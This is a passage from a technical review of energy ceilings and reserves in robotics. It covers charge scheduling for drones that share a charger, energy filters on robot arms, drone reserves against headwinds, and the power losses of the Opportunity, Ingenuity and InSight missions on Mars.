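When drones share a charger, two may need it at once, which could not happen to the six robots with six stations. Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, tested a scheduler that checks the drones' batteries and keeps their arrivals apart. It sorts the drones by remaining flight time. In the simulations, reaching the charger took 18 seconds, the scheduler ran once a second, and each visit occupied a 15-second slot. The second drone in line therefore needed more than 34 seconds of flight left, the third more than 49 and the fourth more than 64. If any of them fell short, the drone with the least time left had to return to the charger early.

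They compared the scheduler with four alternatives in a simulation of four drones that used charge at the same rate:

| Method | Recharging visits | Clashes at the charger | Times charge fell below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different minimum charge for each drone | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Staggered launches | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Battery check only | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Arrival-gap check only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Full meSch | 8 | 0 | 0 |

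Both partial methods failed predictably. Drones that checked only their own charge twice came back all at the same time, because identical batteries run low together. With only the gap check, the drones never clashed but ran out of charge.

More surprisingly, two older methods did as well as meSch on every measure in the table, though meSch applies more widely. One older method gives the drones different minimum charges, but it assumes that a drone can change its velocity instantly. The other staggers the launches, which leaves some drones on the ground at the start. The comparison again omits a fixed low-battery threshold. If all four drones had the same threshold, they would presumably clash just as they did with the battery check.

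In a larger simulation with 40 drones and a stationary charger, the drones came back with 3 ± 1% of their charge. This is efficient, but for a drone that can fly for 20 minutes, 3% is 36 seconds of flight. When the charger was a moving rover, they came back with 8 ± 1.5%, because the rover's position was uncertain and the scheduler reserved enough charge to fly from the meeting point to the farthest edge of a region that should contain the rover 95% of the time. Even if the model is correct, in up to one case in twenty the rover could be farther away than the reserve allows for.

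Naveed and colleagues also flew real drones indoors, three with a fixed charging station and two with a rover, while 17 cameras tracked their positions. The drones kept to both rules during the 150-second runs. However, all the experiments assumed instant recharging, and the 15-second slot was only a buffer between visits. A real battery cannot recharge instantly, so at least the charge gained at each visit must have been simulated.

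### The scheduler on search missions

*Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) combined the scheduler with a planner for search missions. The planner sends drones to each place in proportion to how much information they still need from it. Information about a place goes out of date while no drone is observing it, so the drones have to keep returning. In five simulated environments, this planner left less of the desired information missing than sweeping back and forth in rows or spreading the drones' time evenly.

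The scheduler then had to keep those missions within their energy limits. In six hardware experiments, the charge never fell below zero, the arrivals stayed far enough apart, and the drones did not collide. Two experiments used the search planner, one added a mobile charger, and three had the drones fly fixed looping paths instead. The scheduler worked unchanged with a different planner, which is good evidence that a safety filter can be independent of the software above it.

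The extension also added a fallback for when a message is late or the central computer fails. Each drone stores its place in the queue. If no message arrives in time, the first drone flies home on its last approved path, while the others hover until their turn. They can wait because the gap rule already requires drones further back in the queue to have enough flight time. The evidence for this fallback is mainly a proof, since the hardware experiments concentrated on normal missions.

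The same work gives a formula for the largest number of drones that one charger can support:

N = 1 + (F − R − D)/S, with the fraction rounded down

The number of drones one charger can support depends on the shortest remaining flight time at the start (F), the time to reach the charger (R), the time between decisions (D) and the length of a charging slot (S). Suppose every drone can fly for 20 minutes and the other settings match the simulations. With instant recharging and a 15-second slot, one charger could support 79 drones. If swapping a battery took a minute, the number would fall to 16. If charging took half an hour, it would fall to one, because a second drone could not stay in the air until the first finished charging. The simulations of 30 and 40 drones therefore show that the scheduling calculation can handle many drones, but real fleets of that size would need much faster charging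 or many more chargers.

### Certain to arrive, but not within 200 steps

Blahoudek and colleagues tested their consumption models only in simulation, where recharging filled the battery instantly. Their vehicle was an underwater robot on a 20-by-20 grid with one recharging cell and one target. A weak action used little energy, but the current could carry the vehicle off course. A strong action used much more energy and always moved the vehicle to the intended cell. They ran each of four strategies 10,000 times.

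| Strategy | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | More than 200 |
| Breaks ties in favour of likelier progress | 51.27 |
| Also avoids relying on outcomes with a chance below 30% | 19.53 |
| Also avoids relying on outcomes with a chance below 50% | 15.00 |

The theorem guarantees that the basic strategy reaches the target with probability 1, but in 10,000 runs the strategy never got there within 200 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which has no time limit. The algorithm selects the action that requires the least charge, regardless of how long the journey takes. Blahoudek and colleagues give an example with two actions that require the same charge. One always reaches the target in two steps. The other takes two steps per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, so it needs 20 steps on average. The basic algorithm may choose either.

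The three improved strategies keep the guarantee that the vehicle never runs out of energy. The fastest relied almost entirely on strong actions, so it saved time by using more energy. The best cut-off depends on the mission, and a user has to choose it. For a patrol or a rescue, average mission time should be a requirement alongside the guarantee.

Blahoudek and colleagues also measured the time needed to compute a strategy for each of 15 tasks, averaged over ten runs. They compared their tool with Storm, a general-purpose program that had to treat every combination of position and charge as a separate state. The largest task had 2,500 cells and a battery capacity of 500 units, which gives about 1.25 million combinations. Their tool was faster on all but the small tasks, and its running time did not grow with the battery's capacity, as the theory predicts. They did not test a vehicle that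 heads for the target and turns back at a fixed charge.

### Computing in time and failing rarely

The drone experiments give the clearest evidence that these methods can run in real time. The original guarantee holds only if the whole process finishes before the next decision. With three drones, preparing, sending and checking the plans took 600 ± 150 milliseconds, within the 1.5 seconds the scheduler had for each decision. The drones did most of the computing, and the central computer's work grows only slightly faster than the number of drones.

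The tests are much weaker evidence about rare failures. In the comparison with four drones, the drones returned safely eight times under meSch. If each return had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, all eight would still succeed about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one return in a thousand fails, an operator would need about 3,000 returns without a failure. A drone that recharged eight times a day would take about a year to complete them.

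Simulation can run thousands of returns in an afternoon, but it includes only the failures that someone has put into the model. A simulated battery, for example, does not lose capacity with age or in the cold unless its designer has included those effects. Notomista (2020), in *Long-duration robot autonomy*, argues that robots on long deployments will meet conditions that nobody planned for in the design.

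## Robot tests in which the surroundings changed

A push on a robot arm or a headwind against a drone changes the robot's energy in ways its controller does not account for. Researchers have tested energy limits under several such changes, and ceilings and reserves fail differently. Engineers can calculate in advance how far a push will take an arm over its energy ceiling, and the arm slows down again when the push ends. A drone may be unable to restore its reserve if the trip home suddenly requires more energy.

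### A sudden step, a released string and a push

Califano and colleagues tested their kinetic-energy filter on a Franka Emika Panda arm, which accepted a new torque command every millisecond. The arm's own software cancelled gravity and friction. In the first two experiments, the filter corrected the commands of an impedance controller with a virtual spring of 200 newtons per metre and little damping. The filter intervenes earlier when its parameter γ is smaller. The researchers ran both experiments with γ set to 1, 2, 10 and 50 per second, and once without the filter.

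In the first experiment, the controller's target jumped 40 centimetres to the side, which loaded the virtual spring with 16 joules at once. The arm's kinetic energy reached 2.3 joules without the filter but stayed within the 1-joule ceiling with it. A smaller γ kept the energy further below the ceiling. The filter changed commands only when necessary and, consistent with the proof, never added energy overall.

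The second experiment imitated a tool that slips off the surface it is pressing on. The researchers tied the arm's hand to its base with a string and raised the target by 25 centimetres, so the string carried 50 newtons and the virtual spring held 6.25 joules. Then they released the string. Without the filter, the arm shot upwards and reached about 1.7 joules. The filter removed the excess, but at γ = 50 the arm briefly went slightly over its limit. Califano and colleagues attribute this to motors that could not follow such rapid changes in torque, and suggest that 50 was a little too high for this arm.

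Releasing the string changed the surroundings, but all the energy still came through the motors, where the filter could block it. In the third experiment, the energy came from a person. The researchers switched off the impedance controller, set a ceiling of 0.3 joules with γ = 50, and pushed the arm's hand without a filter, with the ordinary filter, and with a version that also used the arm's estimate of the outside force. Both filters reduced the excess energy. The version with the force estimate brought the peak close to the ceiling, but the arm still exceeded it briefly, which the researchers attributed to a poor estimate. The comparison is only approximate because the pushes were similar in strength and duration but not identical.

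### How far a push takes the arm over its limit

The energy balance determines the size of the excess. Let K be the arm's kinetic energy, Kmax its upper limit, and P the unmodelled power from the push.

1. The filter keeps the net power from the motors and gravity at or below γ(Kmax − K).
2. The push adds P, so K rises no faster than γ(Kmax − K) + P.
3. Above the ceiling, Kmax − K is negative, which means that the filter is braking the arm. K settles when braking removes energy as fast as the push adds it, so that γ(Kmax − K) + P = 0.
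4. The arm therefore settles above its ceiling by

   K − Kmax = P/γ

Califano and colleagues' theorem covers this steady state. Step 2 also bounds the excess before the arm reaches that state. The excess never exceeds P/γ if the arm starts below its ceiling, the outside power never exceeds P, and the motors can brake as hard as the filter requires.

| γ (per second) | Net power allowed 0.5 J below the ceiling | Excess under a steady 10 W push |
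|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 W | 0.2 J |
| 10 | 5 W | 1 J |
| 5 | 2.5 W | 2 J |
| 1 | 0.5 W | 10 J |

A smaller γ therefore makes the arm more cautious in normal use but less resistant to unexpected pushes. It restrains the arm long before the ceiling, but also makes the filter brake weakly once a push has taken the arm past it. A short shove takes the arm less far past the ceiling than the table suggests, because the excess takes roughly 1/γ seconds to build up, or 200 milliseconds at γ = 5. A cautious arm will also often start further below its ceiling, but neither effect helps much against a sustained push.

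To check the formula, Califano and colleagues needed to know the outside power exactly, which a push by hand does not allow. In the fourth experiment, they therefore made the motors imitate a push of constant power and hid the extra torque from the filter. They set the ceiling to zero, so all the arm's kinetic energy counted as excess. For each of six values of γ between 5 and 50, the final energy rose in proportion to the power, with a slope of about 1/γ. This is unusually good evidence for an energy rule, because the measurements matched the excess energy predicted by a proof. The experiment doesn't cover the irregular force of a real person, and the only push the arm had to settle against came from its own motors.

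### When the arm is already outside its safe set

*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes a controller that ranks its goals and gives up the lower ones first. The test applied a vertical force that swung between 25 newtons up and 25 newtons down about every 1.7 seconds. When the kinetic-energy limit ranked above the hand's motion, the controller did not relax the limit to preserve the motion. When the motion ranked first, the controller followed the task better but let the energy go somewhat over the limit. An operator should not treat a limit ranked second as an invariant, because the controller may exceed it to meet the higher-ranked goal.

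Some filters also cannot produce a usable command once a person has pushed the robot out of its safe set. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (Shaw Cortez, Verginis and Dimarogonas, 2020) explains this problem for rules that combine position and energy, such as an energy ceiling that falls to zero at the edge of a permitted region. If someone pushes the arm over that edge and holds it still, the barrier condition requires the safety margin to rise immediately. The margin changes only when the arm moves, so no torque can meet the condition at zero speed, and the torque required at very low speeds is enormous. Applying that torque could hurt the person holding the arm. A plain kinetic-energy ceiling avoids this problem because an arm at rest always satisfies it.

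Outside the region, their controller stops using the barrier condition, cancels gravity and pulls the arm back like a spring. They prove that the controller is passive there. They tested it on a six-joint arm whose hand had to stay within an ellipsoid reaching 75 centimetres from its centre horizontally and about 45 vertically. With their settings, the arm could have at most a quarter of a joule of kinetic energy at the centre and none at the boundary.

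For the first 70 seconds, a person repeatedly pushed the arm out of the region, once far enough to pass through a pose in which many controllers fail, and each time the arm returned. The person then moved the robot's hand too fast inside the region, and the controller damped the motion. Both disturbances broke the rule. The experiment therefore supports a weaker property, that the arm comes back without forcefully resisting the person. For a machine within reach of people, this may matter more than staying strictly within the limit.

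### An aerial robot and a loose cart

Moving objects are a harder test for a flying robot because no bench holds it in place. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues, 2022) describes a flying robot pushing a cart whose mass and friction were not given to its controller. The robot's tilting rotors let it push in any direction, and it made contact through a rigid rod. Its controller combined a virtual spring, a force controller that kept adjusting the push towards a target force, and a program that estimated the outside force. All three could add energy, so each drew on an energy tank through its own power valves.

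In one experiment, the force controller was switched on while the robot was still half a metre from the cart. The valve limited the power during the approach, and the robot made contact smoothly. The energy tank then drained quickly, mostly because of the force estimator, and the robot stopped pushing after the cart had moved 30 centimetres.

In another test, the cart had to roll over a small obstacle. The researchers assumed only that 15 newtons would be enough, set a target of 16, and limited the force controller to 1.5 watts. Without the power limits, the robot accelerated so fast that they had to stop the test. With them, it pushed the cart over the obstacle and continued stably. When the cart breaks free and speeds up, the limit reduces the extra force the controller can apply. At 10 centimetres per second, 1.5 watts allows 15 newtons of extra force, but at half a metre per second it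 allows only 3.

The limits also had drawbacks. The robot never reached its target force, and the individual power limits distorted its estimate of the force on the rod. A version with one shared limit gave a better estimate. Brunner and colleagues had to smooth the valve settings to stop the valves from switching rapidly, and the settings then recovered slowly after each restriction. They describe the result as sometimes too conservative for the task.

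The experiment supports the passivity argument for one kind of surprise. The cart was unknown but passive, so the proof applied whatever its weight. The obstacle test also supports the criticism that a full tank can release its energy too fast, because limiting the power kept the robot stable.

### A headwind on the way home

A reserve is more fragile than a ceiling because the battery reading does not show a change in how much energy the machine must keep. For example, a drone that draws 200 watts and is 500 metres from home needs 10,000 joules (2.8 watt-hours) to return in still air. If it has 15,000 joules left, its margin is 5,000 joules.

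A headwind of 5 metres per second halves the drone's speed over the ground, which raises the energy needed for the return trip to 20,000 joules, or 5.6 watt-hours. The margin immediately falls from 5,000 joules to minus 5,000, so the drone is below a floor it met a moment earlier, although it has used no extra charge. Even if it turns back at once, its battery lasts 75 seconds and it comes down 125 metres short.

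Waiting for the wind to drop is a gamble, because every second in the air uses another 200 joules.

### Finding the way home without a map

Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, tested an energy reserve rule for a robot exploring an unmapped place, where the distance back to the charger is uncertain. A planning program builds the map during the mission and repeatedly computes a route back to the charger. The barrier function is the energy left in the budget minus the energy needed to follow that route at a chosen speed.

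The study simulated a wheeled robot in three mazes, each scaled to 30 by 30 metres, with 50 runs per maze in each condition. The robot could sense walls up to 4 metres away and had a budget of 12,000 joules. Its power model was based on readings from a real rover, plus 20 watts for equipment. The study compared this robot with robots that turned back at a fixed 30%, 50% or 60% of the budget, a comparison that the laboratory trials of other reserve rules did not include.

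| Return speed | Fixed threshold | Area covered under the barrier rule, compared with the threshold | Threshold robots that broke the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 30% | 10% less | Many |
| 0.5 m/s | 50% | 5% more | None |
| 0.5 m/s | 60% | 20% more | None |
| 0.1 m/s | 30% | 24% less | Most |

At the faster speed, a fixed threshold of 50% was safe in every run and reduced exploration only slightly. The barrier rule's advantage appears when the maze or speed changes. According to the rover's power model, ignoring turns, the rover uses about 88 joules per metre on the return trip at 0.5 metres per second but 247 at 0.1, because its equipment draws power for longer. A 30% reserve of 3,600 joules is therefore enough for about 41 metres at the faster speed but less than 15 at the slower one. An operator could find a good threshold for each combination of maze and speed, but would need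 a new one whenever either changed.

Under the barrier rule, the energy left on arrival was consistently close to zero. Fouad and colleagues correctly regard this as full use of the battery, but a robot that arrives with no energy left could not have taken a detour. They also ran one trial with a real rover in corridors, using an energy budget of 7,000 joules and a simulated battery swap at the charger. The rover had also used up its budget when it returned.

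The method assumes that obstacles do not move. The map may be unknown at the start, but a corridor that the robot has already driven through must remain open. Fouad's doctoral thesis, *Control Barrier Functions For Energy Sufficiency In Mobile Robot Systems* (2023), describes another weakness. If something disturbs the robot during its return, the relation between its speed and its power use can become unstable, especially when the planned return speed is high. Fouad suggests keeping some buffer energy for this case.

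### Wind zones and a battery that weakens

A drone in strong wind can fail even when its battery holds plenty of energy. Kidambi (2026), in *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances*, simulated a 1.8-kilogram drone on a 150-second flight of 640 metres at a height of 5 metres. The drone passed through three zones with crosswinds of 12, 7 and 14 metres per second, each with a downdraught. As a battery drains, its voltage drops, and so does the highest speed at which it can turn the rotors. The model included this effect, which most reserve rules leave out.

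The planner could change the drone's height in each zone. For each candidate path, it simulated the whole flight, including the controller, motors and battery, then chose the path with the lowest combined score for energy use, tracking error and other penalties. One version accounted for the weakening battery and another did not.

| Starting charge | Path | Energy used (Wh) | Typical tracking error (m) | Peak rotor speed requested, as a share of what the battery allowed |
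|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Level | 14.11 | 15.5 | Below about 90% |
| 92% | Either planner | 13.06 | 4.3 | 86% |
| 55% | Level | 15.08 | 90.0 | 137% |
| 55% | Planner without battery limits | 13.05 | 4.34 | 107.7% |
| 55% | Planner with battery limits | 12.98 | 4.30 | 107.4% |

With a well-charged battery, flying below the strongest wind saved 7.5% of the energy and cut the tracking error by 72%. The planner with battery information chose the same path as the one without it. At 55% charge, the battery information changed the path but barely affected the outcome. Every plan failed because it required more rotor speed than the battery could deliver and pulled the voltage below its permitted minimum.

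Even at the minimum voltage of 12.8 volts, 55% of the drone's 5 ampere-hours is about 35 watt-hours, more than twice what the flight needed, so a reserve floor based only on energy would have allowed the flight. A reserve for windy conditions must therefore ensure that the battery can supply the trip's highest power as well as its total energy.

The savings apply only in limited conditions. Kidambi gave the planner the position and strength of every wind zone in advance. At 92% charge, the paths also dropped to about 1.3 metres above the ground. At 55%, the planner with battery limits lowered the path by almost the full 5 metres in the first zone. Few real missions could fly this low. The battery model has not been checked against measured flights, and it leaves out ageing and temperature.

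### What the repairs cost

The simplest repair is to lower the energy ceiling by a fixed margin of P/γ, where P is the power of the strongest push. Suppose an arm must stay below 1 joule under pushes of up to 10 watts. At γ = 50 the margin is 0.2 joules, so the engineer sets the ceiling at 0.8 joules, which makes the arm about 11% slower. At γ = 5 no ceiling is low enough, because the push alone adds 2 joules. This suggests choosing the highest γ that the motors can follow and then lowering the ceiling, which resolves the trade-off as long as the engineer can estimate the strongest push.

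Margins against wind cost much more. Suppose the drone leaves with a full battery of 50 watt-hours, flies out in still air, and must always be able to return against a certain headwind:

| Headwind allowed for (m/s) | Energy per metre of return (J) | Farthest safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 10 | No amount is enough | 0 |

The energy required rises steeply as the wind approaches the drone's top speed. Fouad reaches a similar conclusion about drones that share a charger. Assuming the worst discharge rate would cover adverse wind, but it is often very conservative and greatly reduces the number of drones one charger can serve.

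A second repair is to estimate the disturbance and include it in the condition, as Califano and colleagues did in their third experiment. *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025) reports a test of this approach with a position limit. A constant extra voltage applied to an arm's waist joint pushed its hand towards a virtual wall. A filter based on the undisturbed model let the hand cross the wall, while one that compensated for the disturbance kept it on the safe side. However, a constant push is the easiest kind to estimate, and a sudden one has part of its effect before the estimate adjusts.

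Robust and adaptive barrier functions allow for errors that the controller cannot measure, but they need an assumption about how large those errors can be. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the unknown disturbance stays within a bound and does not jump, and that the robot can measure the person's force, for example with a wrist sensor, which does not register someone leaning on the elbow. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, and assuming a larger disturbance restricts the robot more in ordinary use.

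Working harder against the disturbance also uses energy. Kidambi flew the same planned path with four controllers. An adaptive controller tracked the path best, with 15% less error than the basic controller, and used only 0.6% more energy. Another reduced the error by 10% but used 6.4% more energy. For a drone close to its energy reserve, it may be better to let the wind push it slightly off course.

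Replanning is the most flexible repair, and it uses no resources until the drone needs it. The drone that cannot fly 500 metres against the wind can still choose a landing place within 375 metres, or a charger downwind if there is one. But replanning adds no energy, so it works best early, while several options remain. Kidambi's planner makes all its decisions before take-off. He leaves to future work a version that estimates the wind in flight and changes the route, timing or destination when the original mission is no longer possible.

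### A gap in the energy account as an alarm

Tracking a robot's energy can also reveal a change in its surroundings or hardware. A controller can use the motors' work, the effect of gravity and the usual friction to predict how much energy the robot should have. While the robot moves freely, its measured energy should stay close to the prediction. The measured energy falls below the prediction when a collision removes energy and rises above it when something pushes the robot in its direction of motion. A worn bearing or a failing motor also causes a difference, even without contact.

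*On Inverse Inertia Matrix and Contact-Force Model for Robotic Manipulators* (2021) gives the energy balance for an impact modelled as a spring and a damper. At every instant, the remaining kinetic energy, the energy stored in the spring and the energy lost in the damper add up to the kinetic energy before the impact, so any kinetic energy the robot has lost must have gone into the contact.

An energy alarm can miss a contact because power is force times speed in the direction of the force. If someone leans on a stationary arm, or pushes a moving one at right angles to its motion, the force transfers no energy and the alarm doesn't detect it. Many collision detectors therefore compare momentum, which a force changes even when the robot starts at rest. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that this comparison gives one number per joint.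 All the numbers are close to zero in free motion. A collision changes those for the joints between the base and the point of contact, which also shows which part of the arm was hit.

The measured detection times come from alarms based on force and momentum, so they indicate only roughly what an energy alarm could achieve. In the 2021 impact experiments, a Panda arm with a hard rounded tip hit a rigid wall, and a threshold on the joint torques detected the impact within 3 to 5 milliseconds. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) reports tests in which a robot with several legs moving one platform hit or trapped a flexible traffic cone. Its alarm went off when the estimated force passed 12 newtons, after 9 to 58 milliseconds, and the controller then stopped driving the joints. In one test the platform had reached 0.9 metres per second. At that speed it would travel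 about 5 centimetres in 58 milliseconds.

In the earlier worked example of a blow to a free body part, the tissue reached its peak load after about 8 milliseconds. An alarm that takes 9 to 58 milliseconds is too late for the first blow, and one that takes 3 to 5 milliseconds leaves the motors almost no time to react. Alarms can therefore complement an energy ceiling but cannot replace it. They are much more useful against clamping, where the harm comes from a robot that keeps pushing.

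False alarms limit how sensitive the threshold can be. The 2023 experiments needed a threshold of 12 newtons because the estimated and measured forces differed even in normal operation. The most sensitive tenth of the Mainz volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle at 9 newtons or less, so a contact could hurt them without triggering the alarm. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same conflict in tuning the force estimator. A fast estimator lets through sensor noise, causing false alarms that interrupt the work, while one slow enough to suppress the noise reports real contacts late and, if slowed further, misses some. The paper adds inertial sensors to improve detection, which again requires more hardware.

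For a drone, the equivalent alarm compares the energy used per metre with the plan, and it has to respond when use is below the plan as well as above it. If the drone flies out with a 5-metre-per-second wind behind it, 500 metres take 33 seconds and about 6,700 joules instead of 10,000. The same wind will double the energy needed for the return, so an alarm that reacts only to overuse would not sound until the drone turned round.

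### Dangers that the energy account misses

A push, a gust and a longer corridor all change how much energy flows or how much the robot needs. Better estimates and wider margins help with these changes because the quantity being limited is still related to the harm. After other changes, that quantity is no longer related to the harm, so the limit is irrelevant even though every number is still correct.

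If a worker replaces the rounded tip of an arm with an unfinished sheet-metal part of the same weight, the filter still holds the arm below 1 joule, and the gap in the energy account stays at zero. But in the tests on pigs' feet, an unfinished edge began to cut just above 0.78 joules. Neither a more accurate force estimate nor a higher γ would help, because the robot has no information about which tool it carries.

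A blocked charger can also make a reserve inadequate. Even if the battery, energy model and wind are all as expected, the drone can arrive with exactly the planned charge and find a van parked on the landing pad. In a building, a closed door can block the rover's route home. If there is another route, the planner can allow for the longer trip and the reserve rule still works, provided that the robot finds out in time. If there is no other route, no amount of charge is enough. A charger that regularly reports whether it is free and working would address the problem of blocked chargers more directly than a larger battery, but it would have to report before the drone passes the last point from which it can reach an alternative.

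## The record of rovers, aircraft and drones in the field

Machines outside the laboratory have faced many conditions that the experiments left out, including dust storms, faulty gauges and unseen power lines. To keep a reserve, a machine needs an accurate reading of its remaining charge or fuel, a good estimate of how much it will gain and use, and a safe place within reach. Accident reports and mission records show what happens when one of these is missing, and whether human overrides of the rule help.

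### Opportunity and the 2018 dust storm

NASA's Opportunity rover, powered by solar panels and a battery, landed on Mars in January 2004 for a 90-day mission and was still working 14 years later. On 1 June 2018, its panels were producing about 645 watt-hours a day, according to *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update Special Report* (Rayl, 2018). By 10 June they were producing 22 watt-hours a day, almost 100 less than engineers thought a rover of this type needed to survive.

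The cause was dust in the air, which scientists measure as tau. With the sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−tau). Tau at that site is usually about 0.5, so 61% gets through. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, estimated tau at 10.8 on 10 June, a level at which about 0.002% gets through. The panels still produced 3% of their earlier output because dust also scatters light, and some of that scattered light reached them.

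JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018) describes how the rover responded to the storm. An orbiter detected the storm on 30 May, and by 6 June the rover had to shift to minimal operations. Its last transmission arrived on 10 June. When it did not respond two days later, engineers assumed that its battery had fallen below 24 volts. Below that voltage, the rover turns off everything except a clock, which periodically starts the computer to check the charge. If the charge is too low, the computer shuts down again.

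JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018) describes two further fallbacks. If the clock failed, the rover could estimate the time from changes in sunlight, and if it received nothing from Earth for a long time, it would try other ways to communicate. Engineers expected the battery to start recharging once tau fell below 2.

The team had reasons for optimism. Opportunity had survived a 2007 storm in which tau rose to about 5.5 and operations were minimal for two weeks. Rayl reports that the battery still had an estimated 85% of its capacity, and that a thermal model predicted the electronics would stay above their minimum permitted temperature of −40 °C. But the rover never responded, although the team sent more than a thousand commands before the mission ended on 13 February 2019, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019).

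The condition that failed was the forecast of incoming energy. A low-power mode reduces the energy a machine uses but does not increase the energy it receives. A shortfall of 100 watt-hours a day from 10 June to 23 July, by which time the storm had begun to decay, adds up to more than 4,000 watt-hours. That is over six days of the panels' output before the storm, so a somewhat larger reserve would have made little difference. The rover also could not drive to safety, because the storm covered the planet. After 10 June nobody could override anything, because a rover without power cannot receive commands.

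The exact cause of the loss is uncertain. JPL's *NASA’s InSight Sees Power Levels Stabilize After Dust Storm* (2022) attributes it to drained batteries, and NASA's *Ingenuity Adapts for Mars Winter Operations* to cold electronics. Both may be right, because a rover with a drained battery cannot run its heaters.

### How a low battery reset Ingenuity's clock

Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram solar-powered helicopter that communicated with Earth through the Perseverance rover. NASA had planned up to five test flights over about a month. By May 2022 the helicopter had made 28 flights in just over a year, and then it missed a scheduled radio session. NASA traced the silence to a chain of events:

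1. Dust and the approaching winter left the battery with too little charge to last the night.
2. When the charge fell below a set limit, the helicopter cut power to the chip that controlled its heaters, kept the time and scheduled its radio sessions.
3. The heaters went off and the clock reset.
4. The morning sun recharged the battery and the computer restarted, but the clock no longer matched the rover's. The helicopter transmitted when the rover was not listening.

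Controllers had the rover listen for almost the whole of 5 May, and the signal came late that morning. The battery was healthy and 41% charged. The low-battery cut-off had preserved the machine but disabled the clock, which the operators needed to regain contact. Opportunity's low-power mode was better designed in this respect because it kept the clock running after everything else had shut down.

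The operators then lowered the temperature at which the heaters came on from −15 °C to −40 °C. If heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference, holding the battery at −40 °C on a −80 °C night takes about 40% less power than holding it at −15 °C. They also expected the helicopter to shut down quickly instead of spending its charge on heating, so that charge could build up over several days. They accepted more cold damage as a result, since many of the parts were ordinary commercial ones not designed for such temperatures.

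Even with the new setting, the battery was at about 68% charge at sunset later that month and needed at least 70% to last the night. The team expected the gap to grow to 7 percentage points by July and, based on its models, thought no heater setting was likely to keep the electronics warm. The operators therefore stopped trying to keep the helicopter powered overnight. Each morning they used the rover to search for the helicopter's signal, then reset its clock by radio so that it could work later in the day.

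NASA's *Perseverance's Four-Legged Companion is Ready* reports that the Ingenuity helicopter lost power every night for about 260 Martian days. A tilt sensor failed early in this period, and lack of energy grounded the helicopter for two consecutive months. In January 2023 it stayed powered through a night again, and soon its battery was more than 90% charged at the end of the day.

As with Opportunity, the energy flows had changed. Dust reduced the energy coming in, and cold increased the energy going out. The operators' intervention helped, mostly through the morning searches, but only because the helicopter could survive an empty battery. It was on the ground, and a special circuit could thaw and recharge the battery once the sun rose. A drone that runs out of charge in the air cannot recover this way.

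### Why InSight's team switched off its protection

The InSight lander, which arrived on Mars in November 2018 to record marsquakes, had a safe mode that automatically shut down all but essential functions when power ran low. The mode worked as intended when a dust storm triggered it on January 7, 2022. The team regained contact on January 10, and by January 19 the lander had returned to normal operations, though its instruments were still off. Several weeks after the storm, its solar panels were producing almost as much power as before.

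Dust kept settling on the panels, however. Jaillant, Gaudin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjustments of Insight SEIS and APSS operations in an energy-limited context*, describe four planned power levels, from all instruments on to none. In 2022 the seismometer entered its own safe mode four times. Some of these shutdowns were automatic, and controllers ordered the others to prevent a power shortage. One came a few days after the largest quake of the mission, and if the quake had struck slightly later, the team would have missed its most valuable recording.

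JPL's *NASA’s InSight Gets a Few Extra Weeks of Mars Science* (2022) sets out the choice that the team faced in June:

| | Protection on | Protection off |
|---|---|---|
| Seismometer runs until | End of June | Late August or early September |
| Lander expected to run out of power | Around December | Late August or early September |

The InSight team turned the protection off, accepting that a sudden event could end the mission before controllers could react. Bruce Banerdt, the mission's lead scientist, said they did not want to "just survive for the sake of surviving" (Navin, 2023, *InSight Principal Investigator talks Mars lander’s final days*).

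The InSight team's decision to keep the seismometer running is a good answer to Egerstedt's argument that survival should come before the task. Survival matters to a scientific mission mainly because it lets the mission collect more data later. By June 2022 the team had little reason to expect that InSight would ever have more power, so turning the seismometer off for a few months would have preserved nothing useful. The same reasoning would have been wrong in January, when the skies were about to clear.

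Without the automatic rule, the team managed the reserve by hand. Navin reports that the team cut the lander's wake-ups from about a dozen a day to two, ran the seismometer for eight hours, and then let the battery charge for three days. In early October a storm reduced the daily energy from 425 to 275 watt-hours. According to JPL's *NASA’s InSight Waits Out Dust Storm* (2022), the team then planned to turn the seismometer off for two weeks. The automatic system would probably have done the same, but the team could consider the weather forecast and the mission's remaining life.

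The lander last communicated on 15 December 2022, more than three months later than the June plan had predicted and about when it was expected to fail with the protection on. The override therefore seems to have shortened the lander's life little, if at all. However, the extra months added fewer than 20 marsquakes to the catalogue, unless it changed in other ways. JPL had counted more than 1,300 when it announced the plan, and JPL's *NASA Retires InSight Mars Lander Mission After Years of Science* (2022) gives a final total of 1,319.

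InSight's last weeks also show how hard it is to measure the charge left in a nearly empty battery. The battery was normally at about 32 volts and declined slowly to about 27, after which using a little energy caused a large drop. Most wake-ups late in the mission lowered the voltage by about a quarter of a volt or less, but the last one lowered it by almost a full volt, to within about a volt of the 22-volt cut-off. A rule based on voltage alone would have given little warning that the battery was about to run out.

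### Fuel reserves set in law

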